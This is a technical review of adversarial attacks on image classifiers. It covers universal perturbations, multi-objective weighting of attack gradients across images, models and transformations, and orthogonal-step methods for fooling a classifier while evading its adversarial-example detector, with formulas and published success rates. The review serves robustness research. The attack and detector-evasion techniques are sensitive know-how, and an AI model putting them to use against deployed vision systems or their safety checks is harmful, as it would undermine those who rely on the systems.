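The headline result of 85.1 per cent success on ImageNet is for MobileNet, the most vulnerable of seven families of classifier. The average over the families was 69.7 per cent, and the figure for the Swin transformers was 40.8 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2016 because the attacks differed in two ways. Xu and colleagues aimed for one chosen label, which is harder than causing any change of label, but they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32 steps, more than three times the earlier limit. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 96.3 per cent at 32 steps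 to 71.1 per cent at 16. Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness could see most perturbations at 32 steps, though they rated only about a third of the images abnormal. At 16 steps, they saw no perturbation in 64.5 per cent of the images.

UnivIntruder's advantage over other attacks is that it requires little information. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, two attacks that tailor the change to each image averaged 65.3 and 66.9 per cent, nearly as much as UnivIntruder, and both clearly beat it on VGG and DenseNet models. With CLIP as the surrogate, the same two attacks averaged 11.2 and 28.2 per cent. The experiment shows that an attacker does not need a matched surrogate if a visible perturbation is acceptable. Xu and colleagues also tried UnivIntruder on image-search services and commercial vision-language models, with success rates between 53 and 84 per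 cent at 16 steps.

### Training against universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F, the network with the highest fooling rate, by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations, added a randomly chosen one to each of about half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent. A second round raised the rate to 80.0 per cent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 per cent.

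The weakness of this defence is that it trains the network on a fixed collection of patterns. The network can learn to disregard those ten, and the attacker then computes an eleventh. Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes the perturbation change along with the network:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

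Here $y_i$ is the correct label. As Park and colleagues describe it, the method maintains one perturbation for the whole dataset and alternates between strengthening it and training the network against it. Ordinary adversarial training needs a separate perturbation for every training image, so the universal version should take much less computation. A later variant, shared adversarial training, computes a new universal perturbation for each small batch.

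Choi and Farnia point out that universal adversarial training does not settle the question of transfer. There, the attacker chooses a perturbation in response to a given network, but an attacker who hopes for transfer has to choose one before knowing which network it will be used on. Reversing the order can change the best strategy for both sides.

Ordinary adversarial training also protects against universal perturbations. Park and colleagues could still attack the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that resisted amplified perturbations from an ordinary network, but they used a perturbation of length 30, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images was 86.7 per cent, while the ordinary network's was 95.7. Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers defended by adversarial training. It produced the attacker's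 chosen label on 14.7 to 30.4 per cent of images, compared with an average of 96.5 for ordinary classifiers. The defended classifiers still gave the correct label for only 55.7 to 63.5 per cent of perturbed images. The attack was allowed four times the pixel change used in the defences' training.

A defender who cannot retrain a network can try to clean its inputs, with mixed results. After JPEG compression, the perturbations of Zhang and colleagues still had an average fooling rate of 80.1 per cent. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, cut the rate to 39.7 per cent. This almost erased the difference between their method and the mean-gradient attack, which had a rate of 37.8 per cent. Some of the remaining label changes may come from the cleaning itself, since Xu and colleagues found that DiffPure lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on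 unaltered images from 71.1 to 64.8 per cent. Another cleaning method in their tests cut UnivIntruder's success rate on ImageNet from 70.6 to 0.6 per cent, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 69.8 to 32.4 per cent.

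## One perturbation for many images, models and transformations

An attack that optimises the average loss keeps optimising against images it has already fooled. The 2016 algorithm skipped those images, but its later corrections could undo earlier successes. Bui and colleagues proposed a compromise called task-oriented multi-objective optimisation, which protects the goals already met and moves most of the weight to those still unmet. They tested it on perturbations shared by several images, aimed at several classifiers, or required to survive several transformations of an image. In each case, a goal is met when a classifier gives the wrong label, so the attacker can check after every step which goals the perturbation meets.

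### How the weights follow the goals

Suppose there are $m$ goals and the current perturbation meets the first $s$ of them. The new rule adds a penalty $\Omega$ to MGDA's weight problem, with a strength $\lambda$ that the attacker sets:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\nabla f_i(v)\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The penalty is the squared distance from $w$ to the nearest list of weights that gives nothing to the goals already met. To find that list, one sets the first $s$ weights to zero and shares out what they held equally among the other $m-s$. The distance then has a closed form:

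$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{m-s}\Big(1-\sum_{i=s+1}^{m} w_i\Big)^2$$

The expression in the large brackets is the total weight on goals already met. If two of four goals are met and each of the four has a weight of 0.25, the penalty is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The penalty falls to zero when all the weight is on the two unmet goals. If the perturbation has not yet met any goal, the penalty is zero whatever the weights, and the rule is plain MGDA. If $\lambda$ is very large, the rule becomes MGDA on the unmet goals alone. Bui and colleagues avoided that extreme because ignoring the met goals might make the attack unstable.

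Suppose, for example, that the gradients for two goals are $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. MGDA gives the second goal 99 per cent of the weight, whether or not the perturbation already meets it. If only the second goal is met, the rule with the penalty at $\lambda = 100$, the value in the main experiments, minimises $100w_1^2 + 201w_2^2$ and gives that goal only 33 per cent. If only the first goal is met, the second gets 99.7 per cent.

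The attack uses only the signs of the combined gradient, so where all the gradients agree on the sign for a pixel value, every choice of weights gives the same step. In the example, every weighting gives the step $(1, 1)$. On real images, the weights matter at the pixels where the gradients disagree.

### Several images sharing a perturbation

For the first test, Bui and colleagues split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random into groups of equal size and computed one perturbation for each group. The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet18, because attacks on ordinary networks succeeded too often to show differences between the methods. The table gives the average attack success rate over all images.

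| Images per perturbation | Equal weights | Min-max weighting | MGDA | Task-oriented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 50.1% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 39.3% |
| 12 | 27.4% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 16 | 25.5% | 15.7% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 24.3% | 14.7% | 26.8% | 30.1% |

Success on all the images in a group at once was mostly zero, so these perturbations are universal only in a weak sense. The test also used the same images that were used to compute the perturbations, so the figures do not measure transfer to other images.

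The rates probably also overstate the effect of the attacks. The ResNet18 misclassified 13.5 per cent of the test images before any attack, and min-max weighting with groups of 20 scored 14.7 per cent, a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was also small for two other networks and for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, ranging from 0.5 to 3.4 points across all six combinations of network and dataset. These small gaps suggest that the counts include images the network already got wrong. If they do, min-max weighting with 20 images had almost no effect, while the task-oriented rule caused about 17 extra errors per hundred images and equal weights about 11.

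Min-max weighting did best with four images and worst with 20. Bui and colleagues attribute its weaknesses in general to its focus on the worst case, and the formula shows why the number of images matters. Wang and colleagues penalise unequal weights with a regulariser, and when no weight hits zero their formula gives

$$w_i = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{f_i-\bar f}{\gamma}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average loss. An image starts to lose all its weight when its loss is $\gamma/m$ above the average. Bui and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at 3 throughout, so this margin is 0.75 with four images and only 0.15 with 20. A regulariser that spreads the weight well over four images lets a few of the hardest take nearly everything in a group of 20.

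It may also be impossible to fool the model on those hardest images. The ResNet18 still classified 42 per cent of test images correctly when the attacker tailored a perturbation to each one. A random group of 20 contains about eight such images on average, and a group of four contains fewer than two. Min-max weighting concentrates on these images and gives no weight to others on which the attack could succeed. The task-oriented rule also favours images on which the attack may never succeed, but its penalty does not single out those with the lowest loss.

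MGDA beat equal weights at every group size, mainly because it gives more weight to objectives with small gradients, rather than because it guarantees improvement on every objective. In one group of eight images, the three already fooled had gradient norms between 9.9 and 11.5, while the other five had norms between 0.00003 and 1.3. An equally weighted step follows the gradients of the three fooled images almost entirely, which is a measured example of perturbation waste. MGDA gave each fooled image 2 or 3 per cent of the weight and each of the others 18 or 19 per cent. The images with small gradients happened to be the ones not yet fooled, so MGDA had much the same effect as the task-oriented rule.

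Even so, it only partly corrected the imbalance. The images already fooled still contributed most to the step. The product of weight and gradient norm was between 0.27 and 0.30 for each of them, 0.22 for one of the other images and at most 0.02 for the remaining four.

Bui and colleagues argue that dominance evens out over many groups, because the norms at the eight positions in a group are similar when averaged over 100 groups. But they assigned images to positions at random, so these averages would be similar even if the norms within each group were very unequal.

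The advantage of the task-oriented rule depends on the network. It gave the best results on ResNet18 and VGG16 for all groups of eight or more, on both datasets. Against an adversarially trained EfficientNet on CIFAR-10, equal weights did better for all groups of eight or more, with 33.5 per cent compared with 30.4 per cent for groups of 20.

### Four classifiers at once

In the second test each image gets its own perturbation, which has to fool four adversarially trained classifiers. The objectives are now the classifiers' losses. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers:

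| | All four fooled | ResNet18 | VGG16 | GoogLeNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| MGDA | 25.2% | 39.1% | 46.8% | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| Task-oriented rule | 38.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% | 49.3% | 53.4% |
| Average gradient norm | – | 7.15 | 4.29 | 7.35 | 0.98 |
| Average final MGDA weight | – | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Min-max weighting fooled all four models on 35.8 per cent of images. MGDA did worse than equal weights because it gave more than half the weight to EfficientNet, whose gradient was much smaller than the others (last two rows). This fooled EfficientNet more often, but the attack's success rate fell by about ten points on ResNet18 and eleven on GoogLeNet. In the groups of images, a small gradient usually meant that a goal was still unmet. Here it came from EfficientNet's architecture, so MGDA kept giving that model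 the most weight after the attack had fooled it.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Bui and colleagues replaced the four architectures with four ResNet18 networks, whose average gradient norms ranged from 5.7 to 8.4. MGDA now fooled all four on 32.5 per cent of images, compared with 28.2 per cent for equal weights. The task-oriented rule reached 41.0 per cent, so it also helps when no gradient is unusually small.

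The weights in these runs came from an approximate solver, which takes ten small gradient steps in each round and starts from the previous round's weights. Starting MGDA from different weights raised its success on all four architectures from 25.2 to as much as 29.5 per cent. The exact solution does not depend on the starting point, so the solver must have stopped short of it. However, a more accurate solver might produce a worse attack. At the average norms in the table, and with the cosines that Bui and colleagues measured between the gradients, the shortest weighted average of the gradients is EfficientNet's gradient alone. An exact MGDA step would therefore put all the weight on EfficientNet and ignore the other three models. The norms and cosines are averages over images that vary a great deal, so this calculation describes only a typical case.

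An experiment on ImageNet shows how much an attack loses by continuing to optimise against a model it has already fooled. Two of the three classifiers were adversarially trained, and the third was an ordinary ResNet50, which every method fooled on at least 99.8 per cent of images. When any wrong label counted as success, equal weights fooled all three classifiers on 34.2 per cent of images, MGDA on 44.8 per cent and the task-oriented rule on 49.5 per cent. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, the rates were all between 30.3 and 30.7 per cent. A likely reason is that the loss in a targeted attack levels off once a model gives the chosen label, so the fooled model's gradient shrinks even with equal weights. In an untargeted attack the loss can keep rising, so the fooled model continues to influence the step.

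The task-oriented rule's lead over equal weights is large and stable across five random seeds, with average success on the four architectures of 37.6 per cent compared with 28.1. Its 2.3-point lead over min-max weighting is less certain, because Bui and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ partly on this test. Success rose from 29.1 per cent at $\lambda = 1$ to 38.0 at $\lambda = 100$ and fell above 200. They did not report a similar search for min-max weighting's $\gamma$. The task-oriented rule took 1.96 seconds per image, about three times as long as the 0.64 seconds for equal weights.

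Much of the rule's advantage over equal weights disappears on other sets of models. Bui and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet18, MobileNet and EfficientNet. Those computed with the rule fooled all three models on 41.0 per cent of images, compared with 31.7 per cent for equal weights. They then tested the perturbations on sets of three models that kept one of the originals and added two new ones. The rule's lead shrank from 9.2 points to between 0.1 and 1.7. Because every set included an original model, the test does not measure transfer to entirely new models.

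The third test required one perturbation to work on seven versions of an image: the original, two flips, a crop, a rotation and changes of brightness and gamma (a correction to the tones). The task-oriented rule succeeded on all seven for 31.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, min-max weighting for 30.5, equal weights for 26.0 and MGDA for 21.3. MGDA fooled the ResNet18 on 87.5 per cent of upside-down images but on only 33.9 per cent of images flipped left to right. All the methods did far better on upside-down images, perhaps because the network often misclassified them before any attack. When the strength of each transformation varied at random, min-max weighting succeeded on 33.4 per cent of images and the task-oriented rule on 33.0. The task-oriented rule reached that figure only after a fix for gamma changes that sometimes produced infinite gradients.

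### A universal perturbation governed by one network

Equal weights have the opposite bias to MGDA, since they favour the model with the largest gradients or outputs. Weng, Luo and colleagues found an example of this in *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks*. They computed a universal perturbation on 50,000 ImageNet training images and three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Each network gives every class a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. The attack averaged the three networks' logits and computed a single loss from the result.

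To see which network dominated the average, they gave each one the perturbation alone, without an image, and compared its logits with the averaged logits. The correlation was 1.00 for VGG16 and between 0.69 and 0.76 for the other two. VGG16's logits reached the hundreds, while those of the other networks stayed below about 30. The average was therefore close to a third of VGG16's output, and the attack could achieve a low loss by exploiting VGG16 alone. As a result, VGG16's fooling rate was more than 20 points higher than those of the other two, as the first row of the table below shows.

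| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | Average of eight unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | 95.8% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| Min-max weighting | 86.8% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| Non-target term | 90.9% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 75.9% |
| Non-target term and min-max weighting | 91.2% | 89.4% | 86.3% | 77.0% |

Weng and colleagues first tried to restore the balance with a penalty on the difference between each network's class probabilities and those from the averaged logits. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The penalty worked for the first 100 to 125 iterations, and then VGG16 took over again. To explain this, they split the divergence for network $k$ into two parts:

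$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \mathrm{KL}_k^{\text{target}} + (1-p_t)\sum_{i\neq t}\hat p_i \log\frac{\hat p_i}{\hat p_{k,i}}$$

Here $t$ is the label the attack is driving towards, and $p_t$ is its probability under the averaged logits. $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_{k,i}$ are the other classes' probabilities for the averaged logits and for network $k$, each rescaled to sum to 1. As the attack succeeds, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the factor $1-p_t$ approaches zero, so the penalty fades just when VGG16 pulls ahead. At $p_t = 0.99$, the 999 other ImageNet classes get only a hundredth of their full weight.

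To fix this, they left out the target class and the vanishing factor, and penalised only differences among the other classes. Correlations with the average then lay between 0.91 and 0.94 for all three networks. The average fooling rate on unseen networks rose from 67.8 to 75.9 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for the ordinary KL penalty. Balancing the networks weakened the attack on VGG16's relatives. With min-max weighting added, the rate on VGG13 fell from 89.6 to 86.2 per cent, while the rate on ResNet101 rose from 53.9 to 73.9 per cent. Most of the unseen networks belong to the same families as the three used in the attack. GoogLeNet, the one clear exception, remained the hardest to fool at 61.8 per cent.

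Min-max weighting helped here, as it did for Bui and colleagues when there were few objectives. The regulariser may be part of the reason, since Weng and colleagues set $\gamma$ equal to the number of models, so the margin at which an objective loses its weight does not shrink as models are added.

### Do the gradients conflict or only differ in size?

Bui and colleagues concluded that attacks on several models suffer from gradient dominance, not gradient conflict. Their direct evidence is that the average cosine between the four classifiers' gradients was between 0.34 and 0.44 for every pair. Unrelated vectors of the same dimension as a CIFAR-10 image would typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. Changes that harmed one classifier therefore tended to harm the others too, although the average gradient length differed by a factor of more than seven across the classifiers.

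Two methods from multi-task learning provide a further check. PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes a gradient only when it conflicts with another. If $a\cdot b < 0$, it replaces $a$ with

$$a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b$$

which removes the part of $a$ that would lower the other objective, and treats $b$ in the same way. For $a = (2,0)$ and $b = (-1,1)$, the gradients become $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 1)$, which raises both losses, whereas the plain average left the second unchanged. Without conflict, PCGrad does nothing and its step is the plain average. In the attack on four architectures, PCGrad fooled all the models on 28.25 per cent of images and equal weights on 28.21. The match is what one would expect if the gradients rarely conflict.

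CAGrad, the method from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent*, searches within a limited distance of the average gradient for the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across the goals. It reached 30.2 per cent on the four architectures and 35.2 per cent on the four ResNets, better than equal weights in both cases. However, it does not account for which goals the attack has already met, and the task-oriented rule beat it by 7.8 and 5.8 points, respectively.

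The conclusion holds for raw gradients on these four models but is weaker as a general claim. Bui and colleagues did not report cosines between the gradients of different images that share a perturbation, although competition was most severe in that setting and almost no perturbation fooled its whole group. Gradients with a positive cosine can also differ in sign at individual pixels, which matters when the attack uses only signs. If the gradient components behaved like correlated normal variables, a cosine of 0.4 would mean opposite signs at about 37 per cent of pixel values.

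The limit on the perturbation's size can also make gradients compete even when they agree overall. When Bui and colleagues tracked the four losses during an MGDA attack, all of them rose for about ten steps. EfficientNet's loss then kept rising while the other three fell. Once many pixel values have reached their limit, there may be no changes left that raise every model's loss, only changes that raise one model's loss and lower another's. Bui and colleagues interpret the same curves as movement among solutions that are each better on some objectives and worse on others. The limit on size explains why the other models' losses fell when dominance led MGDA to favour EfficientNet.

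Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the opposite diagnosis in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*. To protect a photograph of a face, they add a perturbation that prevents image generators from editing it properly. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed dynamic maximin optimisation.) The perturbation has to work against generators with very different designs. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A VQ-VAE compresses an image into entries from a learned codebook and rebuilds it from them.

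Zhang and colleagues argue that these models' gradients conflict in pixel space, and that adding them causes destructive interference. But the formula they give for this conflict is an expected inner product of about zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla_x L_D,\ \nabla_x L_G\rangle\big] \approx 0$$

where $L_D$ and $L_G$ are the attack losses for the diffusion model and the GAN. Gradients with a zero inner product do not conflict, and their sum raises both losses. For two gradients of equal length at right angles, a step of fixed $\ell_2$ length along the sum achieves 71 per cent of what each model's own best step would. That is a real cost, though the gradients do not cancel. An average of zero could conceal a mixture of agreement and conflict on different images, but the paper reports no measured cosines that would show it.

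The paper's experiments are more consistent with orthogonal attack objectives than with conflicting ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's edit of the protected photograph with its edit of the unprotected one. A similarity score of 1 means the edits are identical, and lower scores mean better protection.

| Protection | Edit by diffusion model | Edit by GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.999 |
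| Designed for diffusion models | 0.639 | 0.801 |
| Designed for GANs | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Sum of both gradients | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| PCGrad | 0.656 | 0.620 |
| Shared feature target | 0.512 | 0.523 |

The simple sum achieved about 80 per cent of the specialised method's reduction on the diffusion model and 77 per cent on the GAN. Strong conflict should have lowered these percentages further. PCGrad did slightly better than the sum on both models, which is some evidence that the gradients sometimes conflicted. The evidence is mixed for a diffusion model and a VQ-VAE, where PCGrad slightly improved protection against the diffusion model, from 0.661 to 0.654, but weakened it against the VQ-VAE, from 0.796 to 0.818.

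Zhang and colleagues propose the method in the last row of the table. They choose a target image with a strong pattern, such as high-contrast stripes, and change the photograph so that each model's encoder, which turns an image into internal features, represents it more like the target. The loss sums the squared distances to the target across the encoders' feature spaces. The researchers argue that this makes the models' gradients align, because all the encoders respond to the same high-level content.

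The comparison cannot establish that, because the method both uses a new loss and scales every gradient to length 1 before adding them. Zhang and colleagues introduced the scaling to stop the largest gradient from dominating, but they did not test the two changes separately. The new loss also looks stronger by itself, since the method beat each specialised attack on the model that attack was designed for. The method's advantage over the simple sum could therefore come from a better loss, less dominance by the largest gradient, or better agreement between gradients.

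The two studies disagree less than their language suggests. Bui and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on the same small images and the same ten classes, and used the same loss for each. Zhang and colleagues combined models with different tasks, training objectives and losses. Gradients could plausibly agree in the first setting and be unrelated in the second. Neither study shows that the gradients of different models point against each other on average. Bui and colleagues did measure large differences in gradient size, and such differences matter enough in Zhang and colleagues' setting that their method removes them.

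### Eight losses for one image

Having many objectives does not by itself make an attack difficult. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) attacks one image and one classifier at a time with eight losses, all substitutes for the same goal, a wrong label. Researchers usually choose one of them, such as cross-entropy or the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit.

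MOS-Attack computes a set of $K$ perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$ for the image and needs only one of them to succeed. For each loss it takes the best value in the set, and then it raises the lowest of these eight values. Since maxima and minima have kinks, it replaces both with smooth approximations:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\ -\mu\log\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}$$

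A smaller $\mu$ brings the formula closer to the true maximum and minimum. With a single perturbation, the formula's gradient is a weighted average of the eight gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{-f_i/\mu}$. The method is then a form of min-max weighting in which weight shifts smoothly towards the lowest loss, but every loss keeps some weight.

Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 17 adversarially trained classifiers, 12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. With five perturbations per image, its success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than that of a standard cross-entropy attack with five restarts. Much of this gain came from having better losses available, since a comparison attack that ran the eight losses separately always came within 0.2 points of MOS-Attack. However, the separate runs needed eight perturbations per image instead of five.

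A single perturbation also came within 0.3 to 0.8 points of the estimated best result on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues made this estimate by running each of the eight losses five times and keeping the most effective of the 40 perturbations for every image. They then checked which losses each important perturbation had served, counting a loss if the perturbation reached more than 75 per cent of the highest value in the set (after rescaling). On CIFAR-10, 61.3 per cent of these perturbations served all eight losses, and on ImageNet 57.8 per cent did. They conclude that the losses conflict little, which makes sense because all eight measure the same event. When four images share a perturbation, there are only four objectives, but each concerns a different event.

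The remaining perturbations tended to work for certain groups of losses together. Guo and colleagues used these patterns to choose three losses, all found by earlier automated searches. On the three CIFAR-10 classifiers they tried, one perturbation computed with these three losses succeeded about as often as five computed with all eight. It also beat a version that used cross-entropy and two margin-based losses by 2.3 to 2.8 points. The grouping may not explain this advantage, because the searched losses were also the most effective when used alone. A fairer control would have combined three equally effective losses from a single group.

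## Fooling a classifier and its detector at the same time

An attacker who fools an image classifier may still fail if a detector also checks the image. The detector is a second model that gives every image a score, and the system rejects images that score above a threshold. The attacker therefore has two goals, to make the classifier give a wrong label and to keep the detector's score below the threshold. In the experiments below, researchers computed a separate perturbation for each image, so none of these perturbations is universal. The experiments are still useful for understanding universal attacks because they show how two goals conflict when the perturbation is limited, without the added requirement that it work on hundreds of other images.

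In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual attack, which combines the competing goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector in a weighted sum, can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. A detector tested only against this attack may therefore look stronger than it is.

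### Why a weighted sum fails

Early attacks on classifiers looked for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label. Gradient descent cannot easily search only among images that the classifier gets wrong, because the boundary of that set is complicated. PGD avoids the difficulty by exchanging the two parts of the problem. The size of the perturbation becomes the constraint, which clipping can enforce, and the classifier's error becomes the objective. A detector adds another complicated constraint, and this time no exchange removes it. Attackers therefore went back to a single loss with a weight $\lambda$:

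$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(f, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the attacker's target label $t$, so it falls as the classifier $f$ gets closer to predicting $t$. The second is the detector's score, shifted so that an image passes if $g(x')$ is below zero.

An attack can reach a low sum without meeting both goals. If each goal's score must be below zero, scores of −5 and +1 fail because the second is positive, while scores of −0.1 and −0.1 succeed. The first pair has the lower sum, −4 compared with −0.2, so minimising the sum favours the failed attack. Bryniarski and colleagues coined the term "perturbation waste" for this problem.

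Raising the weight on the second score above about 4.5 would correct this example, because the successful pair would then have the lower sum. But suppose the attacker could also reach +1 and −5, the same failure with the goals exchanged. The successful pair has a lower sum than this one only if the weight is below about 0.22. If the attacker can reach all three pairs, no weight gives the successful pair the lowest sum.

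The best weight can also change during the search. An unaltered image normally passes the detector, so at the start only the classifier's label has to change, and a large weight on the detector hinders that change. Once the label has changed, the detector may flag the image, and a small weight may not be enough to bring the detector's score back down. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the weight has to suit both stages. In the worst case no fixed weight does, and the attacker would have to adjust it while computing a single adversarial example.

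### Selective and orthogonal steps

Their first remedy, the selective step, works on one goal at a time. Each step lowers only the classifier's loss if the classifier does not yet give the label $t$, and only the detector's score if it does. This removes $\lambda$ and prevents a large gradient for one goal from outweighing a small gradient for the other. The attack may push the detector's score far below zero, but only when the classifier goal is already met. The goal-based weighting of Bui and colleagues uses the same idea.

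Selective steps can still undo each other. In the earlier worked example, the attacker wants to raise two objectives whose gradients are $a = (2,0)$ and $b = (-1,1)$. A step along $a$ raises the first objective at a rate of 4 and lowers the second at a rate of 2. When the attack switches to the second objective, it has to make up for that drop, and a step along $b$ then lowers the first. The attack may go back and forth without ever meeting both goals.

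The orthogonal step removes the part of the chosen gradient that affects the other objective. It uses the same projection as PCGrad, which turns $a$ into $(1,1)$ and $b$ into $(0,1)$. A small step along $(1,1)$ leaves the second objective unchanged to first order, and the first still rises, at a rate of 2 instead of 4. (The projection in the paper's printed formula has the gradients the wrong way round, but the text says clearly that the step should be at right angles to the other goal's gradient.)

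Unlike PCGrad, the orthogonal attack works on one objective at a time and projects whether or not the gradients conflict. When they agree, the projection can remove useful progress. For gradients of $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a plain step along the first would raise both objectives, while the projected step, $(1,-1)$, does nothing for the second. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected step is zero. Bryniarski and colleagues introduced the method because the two gradients are often nearly opposite, but the projected step is then short. The method should therefore help most when the gradients conflict but are not nearly opposite.

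### Four published detectors re-tested

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both kinds of step on four detectors from leading conferences on security and machine learning, none of which anyone had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training. They serve as easy shortcuts for gradient attacks, and the detector looks for the internal activity that the planted patterns cause.
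- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to tell ordinary from adversarial images by the activity in the classifier's dense layers.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that first transforms the image. Its designers expect larger disagreements for adversarial images, which tend to lie near sharply curved decision boundaries.
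- The steganalysis detector borrows a technique for finding hidden messages. It examines the statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels.

The attacker had full access to both models and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave that label and the detector accepted the image. The success rate depends on the detector's threshold, which also sets its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary images it rejects by mistake. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 50 per cent is far stricter than one with a rate of 5 per cent, but it is hardly usable because the detector would reject half of all ordinary images.

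The table gives attack success rates when no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by more than 0.01. The steganalysis test used ImageNet images, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 50% false positives | Orthogonal, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
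| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |

At the more common limit of 8/255, about three times as large, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded on at least 99.6 per cent of images at the 5 per cent false-positive rate. The designers of the honeypot and DLA defences confirmed that the adversarial images worked. The evidence is weaker for the steganalysis detector, because Bryniarski's team rebuilt it with a small neural network as its final stage. Their result applies to the pixel statistics, but not necessarily to the published detector.

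On the honeypot defence and SID, the orthogonal step does much better than the selective step with the strict threshold, but the two hardly differ with a usable one. This fits the account of steps undoing each other, since the strict threshold requires the attack to push the detector's score further down without losing the label. (The paper's text gives more than 99.9 per cent success against the honeypot defence even at 50 per cent false positives, but its table gives 93.) On DLA, the selective step does better at both thresholds in the table. At 8/255 it also does better with the strict threshold, while both kinds of step always succeed with the usable one. Bryniarski and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The two gradients may often agree on DLA, so that projection discards useful progress, but the paper does not report the cosines between them that would settle this.

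These results leave little doubt that the original evaluations were too optimistic, but the reason is less clear. Bryniarski and colleagues compared their success rates with those the defenders published, and did not run a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same detectors. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better loss, more steps or fuller use of the detector's gradients.

If a defence paper tested only attacks that optimise a weighted sum of the two objectives, a low success rate alone cannot show whether the detector is hard to fool or the attacker chose a poor weight. Defenders can also attack their own detector and still miss its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

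### A case where the weighted sum did better

Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences, and a later experiment bears them out. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that combines two scores. One measures how badly a set of small networks reconstructs the classifier's intermediate activity from its last layer. The other measures how much the classifier's output changes when the detector slightly transforms the image. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with orthogonal steps and with weighted sums, at a limit of 8/255. Counting only images that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand, they measured how often the attack failed to fool both models:

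| Attack | Failed attacks, 5% false positives | Failed attacks, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal steps | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, detector weight 0.25 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, detector weight 0.5 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, detector weight 1 | 20.7% | 68.5% |

All three weighted sums beat the orthogonal attack at both thresholds, so testing with the orthogonal attack alone would have made the detector look about ten points more robust than it was. The attacks may have differed in more than how they combined the goals, so the table does not show that weighted sums work better against this detector in general. Success rose with each increase in the weight, so a weight above 1 might have done even better.

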